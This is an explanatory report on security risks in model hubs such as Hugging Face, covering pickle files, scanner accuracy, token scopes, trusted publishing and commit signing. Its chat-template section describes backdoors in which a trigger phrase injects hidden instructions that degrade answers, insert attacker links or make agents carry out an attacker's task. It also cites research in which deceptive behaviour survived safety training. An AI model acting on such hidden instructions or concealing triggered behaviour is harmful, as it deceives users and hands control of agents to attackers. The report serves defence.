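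*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025 contained a pickle file. The repositories with pickle files had about 2.1 billion downloads a month. About 1.7 billion of these were from repositories that also offered Safetensors, the weights-only format, so many users may have received the safe file. More than 400 million were from repositories that offered only pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded models.

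*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) gives a higher figure, classifying 59% of 22,834 model files as unsafe. That total includes NumPy and ONNX files, which Zhao and colleagues considered safe from code injection. If they are right, the figure overstates the problem.

Old files tend to stay in place. Casey and colleagues found that maintainers had not merged 83.5% of the pull requests from Hugging Face's Safetensors conversion tool. Kellas and colleagues noted that maintainers often keep the pickle file after converting a model, so that older programs still work.

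PyTorch now protects users by default with a restricted loader, which blocks calls to functions outside a short approved list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one file needed a function that the loader would block. These 219 had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Some libraries, such as the language-processing library flair, turn the restriction off so that their models will load. One flair model has had more than a million downloads, and people who load it through flair lose the protection without choosing to.

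Avoiding pickle doesn't guarantee safety either. Keras, a library for building neural networks, and Skops, a Hugging Face tool for sharing simpler models, describe a model's structure in JSON, a plain-text data format. The software reads the description and builds the objects it names, so a weak check on those names can let a file run code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six such flaws in the two projects, including one in which Keras silently ignored its safe mode for an older file type. The developers fixed all six, but the paper also reports that Keras versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer ones, so many users may not have the fixes.

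### Chat templates

A chat template is a small program, stored with a language model, that arranges a conversation into the format the model learned during training. It runs each time the user sends a message. A template can add text that the user never sees, and the model may follow that text as an instruction.

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested what a malicious template could do without changing the weights. Their templates added hidden instructions only when a message contained a chosen phrase. Across 18 models, the phrase reduced accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% on average. In another test, the models inserted the researchers' chosen web address more than 80% of the time. Without the phrase, the models performed as well as before, so an ordinary quality check would have found nothing wrong.

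The danger is greater for AI agents, which can use tools such as web browsers and file systems. On a benchmark called AgentDojo, the hidden instructions made two models carry out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of cases, and a third in 19%. Without the trigger phrase, the rate was at most 0.8%. Fogel and colleagues reported that the attack bypassed every defence they tested. This holds for defences that leave the agent usable, but on a second benchmark one defence cut the attack's success rate for one model from 83% to 36%, and the agent then failed all of its ordinary tasks.

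Many people run language models from GGUF files, which package the weights and the template together. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files with only 3,130 distinct templates. A user can compare a model's template with the original developer's, and an unfamiliar template should stand out because there are so few. But Fogel and colleagues warned that companies often customize templates for good reasons, so a simple comparison would raise many false alarms.

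Zhao and colleagues classified GGUF as safe from code injection, but that classification is about what happens when the file loads and does not cover instructions to the model in the template. Safetensors models have the same weakness because they store their templates in a separate file, as threat analysts at Spectrum Security pointed out in 黃 (2026), *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, a Hong Kong news report.

In November 2026 an attacker used templates against real users. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), an account named Mir2k uploaded two language models on 22 and 24 November and changed their templates on 26 November. From then on, the models began every reply with a command that would start a spying program hidden in the model file. Chatting with a model did not infect anyone, because the user still had to run the command (*Скачанные нейросети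 сами предлагают запустить троян*, 2026). A second account published three copies of another model, with templates meant to make AI agents fetch and run a harmful program.

Malspark, the project that discovered the attack, had scanned all 3,273,389 public models on Hugging Face and found only these five. They had been downloaded 2,428 times when Malspark published its findings and 2,807 times a day or two later. The number of victims was probably much smaller, since the count includes repeat downloads and downloads of the Mir2k models from before their templates changed.

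The attackers used their own accounts rather than taking over someone else's. They changed a model after people had started using it, and anyone with write access to an established model could do the same to far more users.

### Weights

An attacker can also hide behaviour in the weights, either by training the model on misleading examples or by editing the weights directly. Someone who takes over a maintainer's account can download the published weights, train them further on their own computer and upload the result. Fogel and colleagues describe such attacks as requiring access to the training process, but that applies only to corrupting the original developer's training.

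Weights are much harder to inspect than templates, which are readable text and often a few hundred lines long. A large model has billions of weights with no individual meaning. Comparing two versions shows which weights changed, but a legitimate update may also change most of them.

Testing the model helps only if the tester happens to use an input that triggers the hidden behaviour. Suppose that one ordinary request in a million does so, and a tester sends 10,000 requests. The chance that none of them triggers it is

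(1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.99,

so the test would miss the behaviour 99 times out of 100. A common trigger is easier to find. One of the November templates responded to the phrase "What is", which a tester would probably use within minutes. An attacker who chooses a rare trigger avoids detection but affects fewer people, unless the attacker can send the trigger to a victim's system.

Further training may not remove the behaviour. Fogel and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave deceptively and found that the behaviour persisted through safety training. People who fine-tune a model may therefore be wrong to assume that their own training has replaced whatever was in it. These were laboratory experiments, so they show that such an attack is possible but not how often anyone has tried it.

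Weights can also store a hidden program without changing the model's answers. The program does nothing until other software extracts and runs it.

### Documentation, renaming and deletion

Harmful documentation can affect even people who use only safe file formats. According to The Hacker News, the fake Privacy Filter's documentation included instructions to run a supposed setup script, which installed the data-stealing program on Windows. Someone who took over the real repository could give its existing users the same instructions, or tell them to turn on trust_remote_code. Siddiq and colleagues found that the code examples in Hugging Face's model documentation included no warning about that setting.

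If someone with write access deletes a repository, programs that download the model at startup will fail, while those with a saved copy can keep working. Maintainers can undo a bad commit, but deleting a repository also removes access to its history, so they may need their own copy to restore the model. Crystal Morin, a strategist at the security company Sysdig, told Infosecurity Magazine that teams should back up model weights as rigorously as they back up databases.

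Hugging Face redirects the old name when a model moves to a new account, but a new model created under that name takes priority over the redirect. If renaming a repository works the same way, it causes less disruption at first, but someone with write access could then put a different model at an address that programs still use. The replacement would have its own commit history, which would not show that the original had moved.

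### How a change reaches users and derived models

A change to a repository's main branch reaches the next program that requests the model without naming a version. Programs that request a fixed commit hash (pinning) keep using the old files, as do programs that read a saved copy without checking the hub for updates.

Saved copies also delay recovery. If the maintainers reverse the change a day later, new downloads are safe, but people who saved the bad version keep it until they download the model again. Siddiq and colleagues noted that malicious code in a saved copy can run each time the model loads, even offline.

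Apart from adapters, derived models that already exist are unaffected, but someone who makes a copy after the change may pass the problem on. What the copy inherits depends on the file:

- Fine-tuned models start from the altered weights, so hidden behaviour may survive in them.
- Converted models usually contain the altered weights and the altered template.
- A malicious pickle file can run on the computer of the person who converts it, but a new file in a weights-only format does not contain the malicious instructions.
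- Custom code and documentation spread only if the person publishing the copy includes them.

These copies can outlast the original. After Hugging Face removed the five malicious models in November 2026, Faisal reported that a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models.

A simple calculation shows why copies matter. Let *d* be the number of downloads a day that request the latest version, and *T* the number of days the bad version stays online. Suppose people publish *c* converted copies a day during that time, and each copy gets *e* downloads a day for *L* days. The expected number of bad downloads is then

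*dT* + *cTeL*.

Suppose a model has 10,000 downloads a day and a bad version stays online for three days. People publish two copies of it a day, and each copy gets 500 downloads a day for 60 days. The original accounts for 10,000 × 3 = 30,000 bad downloads, and the six copies account for 6 × 500 × 60 = 180,000. Most of the bad downloads come from repositories that the attacker never touched and that the original maintainers can't change. These figures are invented and count downloads, not people. Both parts of the total are proportional to the time the bad version stays online, so finding it in three hours instead of three days would cut the expected total by a factor of 24.

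In package registries such as npm, automatic updates can carry one bad release to thousands of other packages without any action by their publishers. A derived model usually doesn't update automatically when its parent changes, so the immediate reach of a changed model is often smaller. Unlike an npm package, a model in a weights-only format also can't run code when it loads.

In other respects, a changed model may have a greater reach. An online service that requests the latest model whenever it starts a new server can receive the change without anyone choosing to update. Corrections also spread less well than on npm, where a corrected release can reach dependent packages by the same automatic route as the bad one. The publisher of a converted copy of a bad model has to notice the problem and make a new copy. Incomplete records of which model came from which make it difficult for the original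 maintainers to warn everyone.

Custom code can also create chains like those on npm, since the code in one repository may download files from another. Someone who changed the second repository could affect users of the first, even if those users had pinned the model they requested. Siddiq and colleagues found 3,803 places on Hugging Face where custom code downloaded files from the hub in a way that Bandit flags as unsafe, typically without pinning a version.

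### What scanners catch and miss

Hugging Face scans files after every push. Siddiq and colleagues list ClamAV for known malware, a scanner for dangerous functions in pickle files, TruffleHog for leaked secrets, and commercial scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, about 3.7% of the repositories. Zhao and colleagues, who used a stricter analysis of what the code did, found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about 0.013%. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that most of Protect AI's warnings concern risky features in harmless models.

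Kellas and colleagues tested two scanners and two restricted loaders on 84 malicious and 252 harmless pickle models:

| Tool | How it works | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Searches for known dangerous functions | 9 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| ModelTracer | Watches what the model does as it loads | 40 of 84 | 0 of 252 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Allows only a fixed list of functions | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 |
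| PickleBall | Allows only the functions that each library's models need | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 |

The researchers both developed PickleBall and assembled the test models, including some artificial malicious ones, so its results may look better here than they would elsewhere. The table still shows a trade-off between stopping attacks and accepting legitimate models. Scanners look for functions on a list of dangerous ones and miss attacks that use others, while loaders that allow only approved functions stop more attacks but also reject many legitimate models.

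False alarms become a serious problem when malicious models are rare. If 13 of 100,000 models were malicious, the rate Zhao and colleagues found, and ModelScan had the same error rates as on the test set, it would catch about 12 and wrongly flag about 6,300. Only about one warning in 500 would be real. This is a rough estimate because Hugging Face's mix of models differs from the test set, but it helps explain why users might learn to ignore warnings.

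With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded working attacks based on the six flaws they had found, several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face's scanners labelled three of the attacks "Unsafe" and two, both in the Skops format, "Safe". The sixth never received a final label because one scan was still queued. None of the scanners supported Skops, yet Protect AI reported "No issue" for both Skops files. Hugging Face also marked two harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained a feature that can hold code. Using several scanners helped, because only Protect AI recognized one of the attacks and only JFrog recognized another. The heise online news report *Hugging Face* describes two other malicious pickle models that the hub's scanners missed.

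The scanners are weakest against changes that involve no malicious code. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several models with malicious templates, and Hugging Face's scan of the one they documented raised no warning. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models on personal computers, but neither had committed to a fix when the research was published. The scanners also do not check weights for hidden behaviour, so an attacker with a maintainer's account could change how a model answers without triggering a malware warning.

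Users may still rely on the labels. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that scans its files. The sample was small, and a third of the participants did not work mainly in machine learning or AI. Their confidence is reasonable for well-known malware, but a "Safe" label can also mean that no scanner could check the file.

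## Narrowing credentials: scoped tokens, trusted publishers and organization policies

Hugging Face's scanners don't check weights for hidden behaviour, so users' safety depends heavily on who can upload them. Maintainers can limit the damage from a stolen credential by letting it change fewer repositories and expire sooner. Organizations can impose some of these limits on their members, but mostly on paid plans.

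### Fine-grained tokens and presets

Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* presents fine-grained tokens as a way to enforce least privilege. These tokens also make it safer to share access. If an application needs to download a gated model, one member can get permission and give the application a token that reads only that model. Colleagues who handle the token cannot use it to open the member's other repositories.

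Choosing a token's permissions one at a time is tedious, and a program fails if its token lacks one it needs. In July 2026 Hugging Face added five token presets: Read-Only, Inference, Write, CI/CD (for automated build and release jobs) and Full Access. Users see a summary of what the token can do before they create it, and can still choose individual permissions.

The Full Access preset probably encourages broad grants, because it is the quickest way to avoid permission errors. With all three organizations attached, it would again give the researcher's token access to about 205 repositories. An organization that accepts only fine-grained tokens would presumably accept this one, since the rule concerns the type of token, not its breadth. The preset is still slightly safer than a classic token because the owner has to attach each organization, so it presumably wouldn't cover one the owner joins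 later.

The other presets make a narrow token as easy to create as a broad one. Each preset also has its own link, so a tutorial author can send readers straight to a Read-Only token, although a careless one could just as easily link to Full Access. Hugging Face could learn which effect is stronger by counting how often people choose each preset, but it announced the feature without any usage figures.

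Applications can also gain access when people sign in to them with a Hugging Face account. The developer requests particular permissions, which the user then approves. One permission lets the application create repositories and use only those it created. Another gives it full access to the user's personal repositories, including the right to delete them. A training service that uploads new models for its customers needs only the first permission.

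### How trusted publishing works

Even a narrow token is a secret that someone has to store. In June 2026, Hugging Face announced in *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* that maintainers could publish without storing a token from a build service such as GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs, for example whenever someone changes a project's code. The method, called trusted publishing, uses OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another.

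Suppose Dana keeps the training code for one of her models on GitHub and wants a workflow, a file of automated steps, to upload each new version. According to Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers*, the process works as follows:

1. Dana opens the model's settings on Hugging Face and enters the name of the GitHub repository she trusts. She can also specify a branch and a workflow file. She needs write permission on the model to do this.
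2. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed identity token that records which repository, branch and workflow the job belongs to.
3. The job sends this identity token to Hugging Face and names the model it wants to change.
4. Hugging Face checks GitHub's signature, checks that GitHub issued the token for use with Hugging Face, and compares the details with Dana's settings. Every detail she entered must match exactly.
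5. If the checks succeed, Hugging Face returns an access token that can change only that model and expires after 60 minutes.
6. The job uploads the new version. Hugging Face attributes the change to a system user and includes a reference to the identity that requested it.

The access token expires an hour after the job requests it, so a long training run can request one at the end. If an upload takes more than an hour, the job has to request another.

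On Hugging Face, a job that updates two models needs two tokens. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, issues tokens that last 15 minutes, but each one covers every project that trusts the workflow. If 20 projects trusted the same workflow, a thief with one stolen token could change all 20 on PyPI but only one on Hugging Face. Someone who controlled the workflow itself could change all 20 on either site.

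The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes guidance by Larson of the Python Software Foundation on setting up trusted publishing for package repositories. It recommends exchanging the identity token for the registry's own short-lived token, as Hugging Face does, and writing separate checks for each build service, because the services record different details and a generic set of checks may not identify a job reliably. Hugging Face has ready-made settings for four services but accepts any that follows the standard, including a company's own login system. People who use other services can therefore use trusted publishing too, but they have to work out for themselves which details identify the right job.

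### Risks that remain with trusted publishing

Trusted publishing doesn't protect a model if an attacker controls the workflow. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns that, by default, anyone who can commit freely to the GitHub repository can also change the workflow. If 15 people can commit to Dana's training code but only two can write to the model on Hugging Face, trusted publishing could give all 15 a way to change the model, while a list of the model's writers would still show two names. Trusted publishing can therefore widen access even though each token lasts only an hour.

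Dana can reduce this risk by specifying the branch and workflow file and by controlling who may change them. PyPI also recommends that publishing jobs wait for a named person's approval, and that only people who should have a token be able to use a trusted publisher.

Another danger is that a workflow may install dozens of packages before it uploads a model, and a malicious package could use the job's identity. PyPI recommends building the release in one job and publishing it in another with as few steps as possible, so that less code runs with access to the identity.

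Trusted publishers on PyPI also belong to the project, so removing the maintainer who set one up does not remove it. The same is presumably true on Hugging Face, where they are part of a repository's settings. Anyone with write permission can add one, so an attacker who briefly controlled Dana's account could leave behind a trusted publisher that still worked after she had changed her password and cancelled her tokens. Organizations should check for added publishers after any account takeover.

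Reuse of abandoned account names is a problem for trusted publishing too. If a registry identifies a GitHub repository only by its name, a stranger who later registers that name could publish in its place. Larson recommends that registries also look up and store the fixed numeric identifier behind the name. According to npm's *Trusted publishers*, a new trusted publisher on npm must complete its first release within two days, and npm then ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub has since made such checks easier by including fixed identifiers by default in the identity tokens of repositories created since 15 July 2026. Older repositories can opt in, according to Posit's *Trusted publishing*. Hugging Face's example settings use the repository's name, so a maintainer who deletes a GitHub repository should also delete any trusted publisher linked to it.

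Setting up a trusted publisher does not disable existing tokens. If Dana leaves an old write token on a server, a thief can still use it. On npm, a package's maintainers can disallow tokens for that package. They can also require a person to approve each release with a second login factor, and this requirement is the default for trusted publishers created since September 2026. Hugging Face organizations can ban classic tokens, but the ban covers the whole organization and requires a paid plan.

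### Comparing exposure in repository-hours

A crude way to compare credentials is to multiply the number of repositories each one can change by the number of hours a thief could use it. Suppose the researcher's write token leaks on the day it is created and works for another 180 days. The exposure is

205 repositories × 180 days × 24 hours = 885,600 repository-hours.

A token from a trusted publisher covers one repository for one hour, or one repository-hour. The cases in between separate the effects of scope and time:

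| Leak | Repositories | Hours | Repository-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write token, unrevoked for 180 days | 205 | 4,320 | 885,600 |
| Fine-grained token for one model, unrevoked for 180 days | 1 | 4,320 | 4,320 |
| Write token, revoked after an hour | 205 | 1 | 205 |
| Trusted publisher's token | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Control of a workflow that 20 repositories trust, for 180 days | 20 | 4,320 | 86,400 |

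In this example, time accounts for more of the difference than scope does, but the measure exaggerates the importance of time. An attacker needs only a few minutes to change a model, and a program could change all 205 within the hour. Revoking the write token quickly lowers the total from 885,600 to 205 but might not protect any repository from a prepared attacker.

A short lifetime helps most when the thief is slow to find the token. Suppose that each day there is a 1% chance that an attacker finds a leaked token. Over 180 days the chance is

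1 − 0.99^180 ≈ 84%,

but during a single hour it is only about 0.04%. The 1% is invented, and the chance would be far higher for a token in public code that attackers search automatically.

The last row assumes that an attacker keeps control of the workflow and can request new tokens whenever the old ones expire. In that case, the one-hour limit offers no protection, and 20 repositories are exposed for the whole period. The calculation also weights all repositories equally, whether they hold an abandoned test model or one with millions of downloads.

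### Adoption and effect

PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023. According to PyPI's *Trusted Publishing is popular, now for GitLab Self-Managed and Organizations*, about 45,000 projects had set it up by late 2025. The share of files uploaded through trusted publishing rose from about 10% in February 2024 to over 25% in October 2025.

PyPI received 241,000 files in the first of those months and 377,000 in the second, so uploads without trusted publishing also rose, from about 217,000 to about 280,000. Trusted publishing accounted for roughly half of the total growth.

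*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sampled packages from five registries and examined their releases since April 2024. On PyPI, 40% of the packages had at least one release that named a trusted publisher. On crates.io, the registry for the Rust programming language, 13% had a release with a trusted-publishing record. These shares are probably higher than those for the registries as a whole, because the study included only packages with at least four releases in the period. A project with one such release may also still use tokens.

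There is less evidence about whether trusted publishing prevents attacks. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 incidents from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages, 10 on npm and two on PyPI. In six, the attacker had only a publishing token. If those projects had published only through trusted publishers, there would have been no long-lived publishing token to steal. In the other six, the attacker controlled a maintainer's account and might have been able to change the project's publishing settings. Santos-Grueiro chose the incidents from public reports, so the even split isn't a reliable estimate of how often each kind occurs.

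The study also covered npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026. Only 17.5% of the attacked packages had an earlier release with a trusted publisher or a signed record of how a workflow built it. Such packages may be safer, or the low share may only reflect how few packages had these features, especially in the earlier years. Attackers also succeeded against some projects that already published from workflows, possibly because other credentials still worked. A better test would compare how often attackers take over similar packages with and without trusted publishing.

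These figures all come from package registries and don't measure the effect on model hubs. Hugging Face's version is much newer, and many models are uploaded from a researcher's own computer or a private cluster. These maintainers would first have to move their uploads to a service that can issue signed identities.

### Organization policies on tokens

Organizations on the Team and Enterprise plans can control which tokens work on their repositories. Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* describes three policies:

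| Policy | Classic read and write tokens | Fine-grained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Allow all tokens (default) | Accepted | Accepted |
| Fine-grained only | Refused | Accepted |
| Administrator approval | Refused | Accepted after approval, except those that administrators create |

Under the approval policy, members cannot use a new token on the organization's repositories until an administrator has reviewed it. Up to five administrators receive an email with a link to the request. They can deny a token and later change their minds. The review gives them a chance to notice a token made with the Full Access preset, which the fine-grained-only policy would let through. But if each of the example organization's 30 members followed Hugging Face's advice and made three tokens for three different uses, administrators would have 90 to review.

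Hugging Face approves administrators' own tokens automatically and notifies no one. An administrator could approve the request anyway, but administrators have the widest access in the organization, so a leaked administrator token could do the most damage. An attacker who took over an administrator's account could also create new tokens without triggering a review. Requiring a second administrator's approval would follow Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege, but an organization with only one administrator could not do this.

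GitHub's defaults are stricter for fine-grained tokens but looser for classic ones. According to GitHub's *Enforcing policies for personal access tokens in your enterprise*, organizations require approval for fine-grained tokens unless they turn the requirement off. Classic tokens need no approval unless the organization has restricted them, so a member can avoid review by using the older, broader type. Hugging Face's approval policy prevents this by refusing classic tokens altogether.

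Access tokens on Hugging Face normally last until someone revokes them. CircleCI, a build service, announced in *New Expiry Requirements for Personal API Tokens* that new personal tokens must expire within a year. A one-year limit would have made no difference in the 180-day example. A 30-day limit would have reduced the exposure from 885,600 to 147,600 repository-hours, but the researcher would have had to replace the token every month.

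Enterprise organizations can also use service accounts, which let automated jobs continue when someone leaves. Hugging Face does not charge for them as extra users. Their tokens are still stored secrets, so trusted publishing is safer where a build service can do the work. Service accounts suit jobs on private servers that have no such service.

Token exchange lets a company's own system request short-lived tokens on behalf of its members. These tokens work only within the organization and expire after eight hours by default, though an administrator can extend this to up to 30 days. However, the system authenticates with a single secret, and anyone who obtains it can issue tokens for any member. The company has fewer long-lived tokens to protect, but a leak of this secret is more serious.

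### Two-factor authentication and single sign-on

Limits on tokens do little against an attacker who can log in as the maintainer. According to Hugging Face's *Two-Factor Authentication (2FA)*, any user can turn on two-factor authentication, which requires a one-time code from an app in addition to the password at each login. This protects against a stolen password, but an attacker can also collect the code through a fake login page. It doesn't protect a leaked token, because programs that use tokens don't log in with a password and code.

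On Hugging Face, only organizations on a paid plan can require all their members to use two-factor authentication, according to the company's *Advanced Security*. GitHub lets free organizations require it too, according to its *Requiring two-factor authentication in your organization*. In March 2023, GitHub also began requiring people who contribute code to turn on two-factor authentication, whether or not their organizations required it.

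Hugging Face's *Single Sign-On (SSO)* describes two forms of single sign-on. The basic form, on the Team and Enterprise plans, adds a company login on top of the normal Hugging Face login when members use the organization's resources. The managed form, on the Enterprise Plus plan, replaces the Hugging Face login and gives the company control of its employees' accounts.

A company with managed accounts can also block employees from using them to join other organizations. The researcher would then need one account for the company's 150 repositories and another for the remaining 55. A token of any type leaked from the volunteer project could no longer affect the company. However, the researcher would have to maintain both accounts, and the company's name would no longer appear beside their other work.

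### Revoking leaked tokens

Hugging Face has a public endpoint where programs can report several leaked tokens at once, so companies that search for leaked secrets can automatically report the tokens they find. Hugging Face gives the same response whether or not a submitted token exists, so that thieves can't use the endpoint to check which tokens are real.

The endpoint lets a stranger interrupt someone's work, since programs that use a cancelled token stop working until the owner replaces it. This risk seems acceptable because the stranger already has the token and could do far worse with it.

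When a member's token is too broad but has not leaked, revocation by an administrator is the better choice because it covers only one organization and does not affect the member's other projects.

Revocation depends on someone finding the token first. Gu and colleagues found 2,934 different tokens in the source code of 3,209 Hugging Face applications, although the hub already scanned for secrets. Many were for other services, but Hugging Face keys were among the most common types. The researchers found another 357 tokens in packaged copies of Hugging Face applications. Revoking a token also doesn't undo changes a thief has already made.

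### What small volunteer teams can use

Hugging Face's *Team & Enterprise plans* gives the prices, and the table shows the cheapest plan for each protection. Hugging Face doesn't list trusted publishing among its paid features.

| Plan | Price per user per month | Protections it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Fine-grained tokens, trusted publishing, optional two-factor authentication, public revocation, contributor role |
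| Team | $20 | Required two-factor authentication, token policies and approval, basic single sign-on, resource groups, audit logs |
| Enterprise | From $50 | Revocation of members' tokens, service accounts, token exchange |
| Enterprise Plus | Negotiated | Managed single sign-on, control over joining other organizations |

A volunteer project with ten members would pay $2,400 a year for the Team plan and at least $6,000 for Enterprise. Many such projects have no income, so they rely on the free protections. If every member turned on two-factor authentication, deleted their classic tokens and published through a well-protected workflow, a leaked token could do very little damage.

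However, a free organization cannot enforce any of this or easily check it. Its administrators can't list the tokens that work on its repositories, so one member's forgotten write token can expose every model that member can change. Hugging Face could help by letting free organizations require two-factor authentication, as GitHub does, and refuse classic tokens. Both are simple settings, and a popular volunteer project may have as many users as a company's models.

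Trusted publishing is free, but setting it up takes time and some knowledge of build services. Larson notes that it needs little or no maintenance after that, which suits a project whose volunteers come and go. A team that releases one model a year may find a fine-grained token simpler, as long as someone creates it for the release and deletes it afterwards.

A small team can also have most of its volunteers send pull requests from outside the organization. If only three of the ten volunteers remained members, the Team plan would cost $720 a year instead of $2,400, and an attacker would have three accounts to target instead of ten. The three members would have to review everyone else's work.

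## Checking changes: review, signatures, pinning and logs

A small team that takes most of its changes as pull requests relies on a few members to check them. Their review can stop a bad change before it reaches the main branch. Signatures show users where a change came from, and pinning keeps a change out until they choose to adopt it. Logs help an organization see afterwards what happened.

### Pull requests and direct pushes

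Hugging Face's *Pull requests and Discussions* describes a simpler process than GitHub's, where contributors usually copy a repository to their own account before proposing a change. On Hugging Face, contributors push the proposal to a separate reference inside the original repository, and people who clone (copy) the repository don't receive it unless they ask for it. Reviewers can view the altered files and comment on them, and nobody can merge a draft until its author publishes it. Maintainers can also switch pull requests off.

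Hugging Face built pull requests for outsiders, and its *Introducing Pull Requests and Discussions* suggests uses such as improving a model's documentation or supplying weights for another software library. Members with write access don't need them, because they can push directly to main. Neither the documentation on pull requests nor the hub's list of security features mentions a way to block direct pushes or require a second person's approval, so Hugging Face appears unable to enforce review. ABC Center's *The Hugging Face Workflow*, a research centre's guide for its members, calls it "preferable" not to commit everything directly to main. That custom prevents accidents, but someone who steals a member's token can ignore it.

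GitHub can enforce review. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, an administrator can set conditions that collaborators must meet before they push or merge, and this is free for public repositories. One common condition is approval by another person.

The example organization with five teams shows what such a rule could achieve. Nine accounts could change any given model there, six belonging to the team and three to admins. Suppose each account has a 1% chance of takeover in a year, independent of the others. If any one account can push, the chance that an attacker can change the model is

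1 − 0.99^9 ≈ 8.6%.

If every change needs two accounts, the attacker must take over at least two of the nine, and the chance falls to

1 − 0.99^9 − 9 × 0.01 × 0.99^8 ≈ 0.34%.

In theory, the rule reduces the risk by a factor of about 25. The real reduction would be smaller, because one phishing campaign may catch several colleagues and a hurried reviewer may approve anything from a familiar name. An administrator who can switch the rule off could also bypass it alone.

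An organization on Hugging Face can get close to this protection by publishing from GitHub. Its members would have only the read role on Hugging Face and would propose changes to a protected branch on GitHub. After a colleague approved a change, a workflow on that branch would upload it through a trusted publisher. Hugging Face's *Interact with Discussions and Pull Requests* describes a Python library for working with pull requests, so an organization could also write its own program to check approvals on the hub. Either way, the organization's admins on Hugging Face could still push directly, so it would need to keep their number small.

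Reviewers can read code, configuration, documentation and chat templates, but they cannot read weights, and how well they can check them depends on the change. If someone converts a file from pickle to Safetensors without altering its precision, the numbers should be identical, so a reviewer can repeat the conversion in a safe environment and compare the results. If someone submits newly trained weights, the reviewer can only test the model and ask the submitter how they trained it.

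Required approval would also be impossible for many repositories. Osborne and colleagues found that 87% of repositories had a single contributor, who would have nobody to ask for approval. The requirement suits organizations with popular models and several maintainers.

OpenMMLab's maintainers review every submission, but Siddiq and colleagues report that Bandit, one of the insecure-code checkers they used, found problems in 12 of OpenMMLab's 16 repositories. Most of these problems were minor coding habits, and 16 repositories are too few for a comparison with other hubs. Still, the result suggests that human reviewers miss some problems an automated check would catch.

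### Signed commits

Git lets people put any name on a commit. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* illustrates this with a joke about impersonating Elon Musk. The hub checks whether someone may push to a repository, but this does not prove they wrote the commits they push.

A digital signature provides evidence of who signed a commit. The maintainer uses a program such as GPG to create two linked keys, keeps the private key *sk* secret and publishes the public key *pk*. Signing a message *m* with *sk* produces a signature *s*. Anyone with *pk* can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if someone used *sk* to sign exactly *m*. For a signed commit, *m* is the commit, which includes the hash of the previous commit. Maintainers can add their public key to their Hugging Face profile, and the website then marks their signed commits as verified.

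Jiang and colleagues' 2023 study found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21%), using data from August 2022. Only two of the 199 verified organizations had a repository with signed commits. The hub now hosts more than two million models, so the present rate could be very different.

A new count would also need to separate commits signed by users from those signed by the Git host. Some hosts sign commits on users' behalf, as GitHub does for edits made on its website. Such a signature shows that the change came through the website under a particular login, so it gives no protection if a thief was logged in.

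Jiang and colleagues warned that unsigned repositories are open to spoofing and tampering, and that a member could deny having made a change. Signing helps with spoofing and denial, but it prevents tampering only if someone rejects unsigned commits, because a thief with a write token can still push them. Users who know that the maintainer signs everything may notice a missing signature, but on a hub where almost nobody signed commits, an unsigned one would have looked normal.

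Users who don't want to rely on the website's "verified" mark must get the maintainer's public key elsewhere. In *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user asked whether the hub published these keys at a standard address, as GitHub does. The answer was no, though the company had discussed the idea. Commits marked verified on the website could fail a check on the user's own computer because the key was missing. Hugging Face may have changed this since.

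### Signed model files

A commit signature covers a commit in a repository's history, but users often receive a model without that history, for instance from a company's internal storage or another hub. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attacker who alters a model on a mirror site or in a saved copy while the original repository stays clean. Checking the original's commits would not reveal the change.

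The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing software computes a hash of each file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The user's computer recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest, so a single altered weight makes the check fail. The signature is a separate file that can be copied with the model to any hub.

Publishers can sign with their own private key or use Sigstore, a public service that verifies an identity, such as an email address or a build workflow, and then issues a certificate valid for a few minutes. Publishers who use Sigstore have no long-lived key to guard. Sigstore also records each signature in a public log, which publishers can check for signatures they did not make.

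The original developer's signature stops matching once someone converts or fine-tunes the model, because the new files contain different bytes. Whoever made the new version has to sign it, and users then have to trust that person. This limits what original developers can do by signing their models, since converted models from lmstudio-community alone accounted for 16.4% of recent downloads.

A valid signature also does not show that the model is safe or current. A malicious member can sign a harmful model, and an old version with a known flaw keeps its signature. The user needs to know which identity should have signed and which version to expect.

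### When the attacker has the signing key

Signature verification shows that someone used a certain private key. If a maintainer keeps their signing key on the same laptop as their access token, a program that steals one can probably steal the other. The attacker can then sign commits that pass verification, and the maintainer's colleagues may trust those commits more than unsigned ones.

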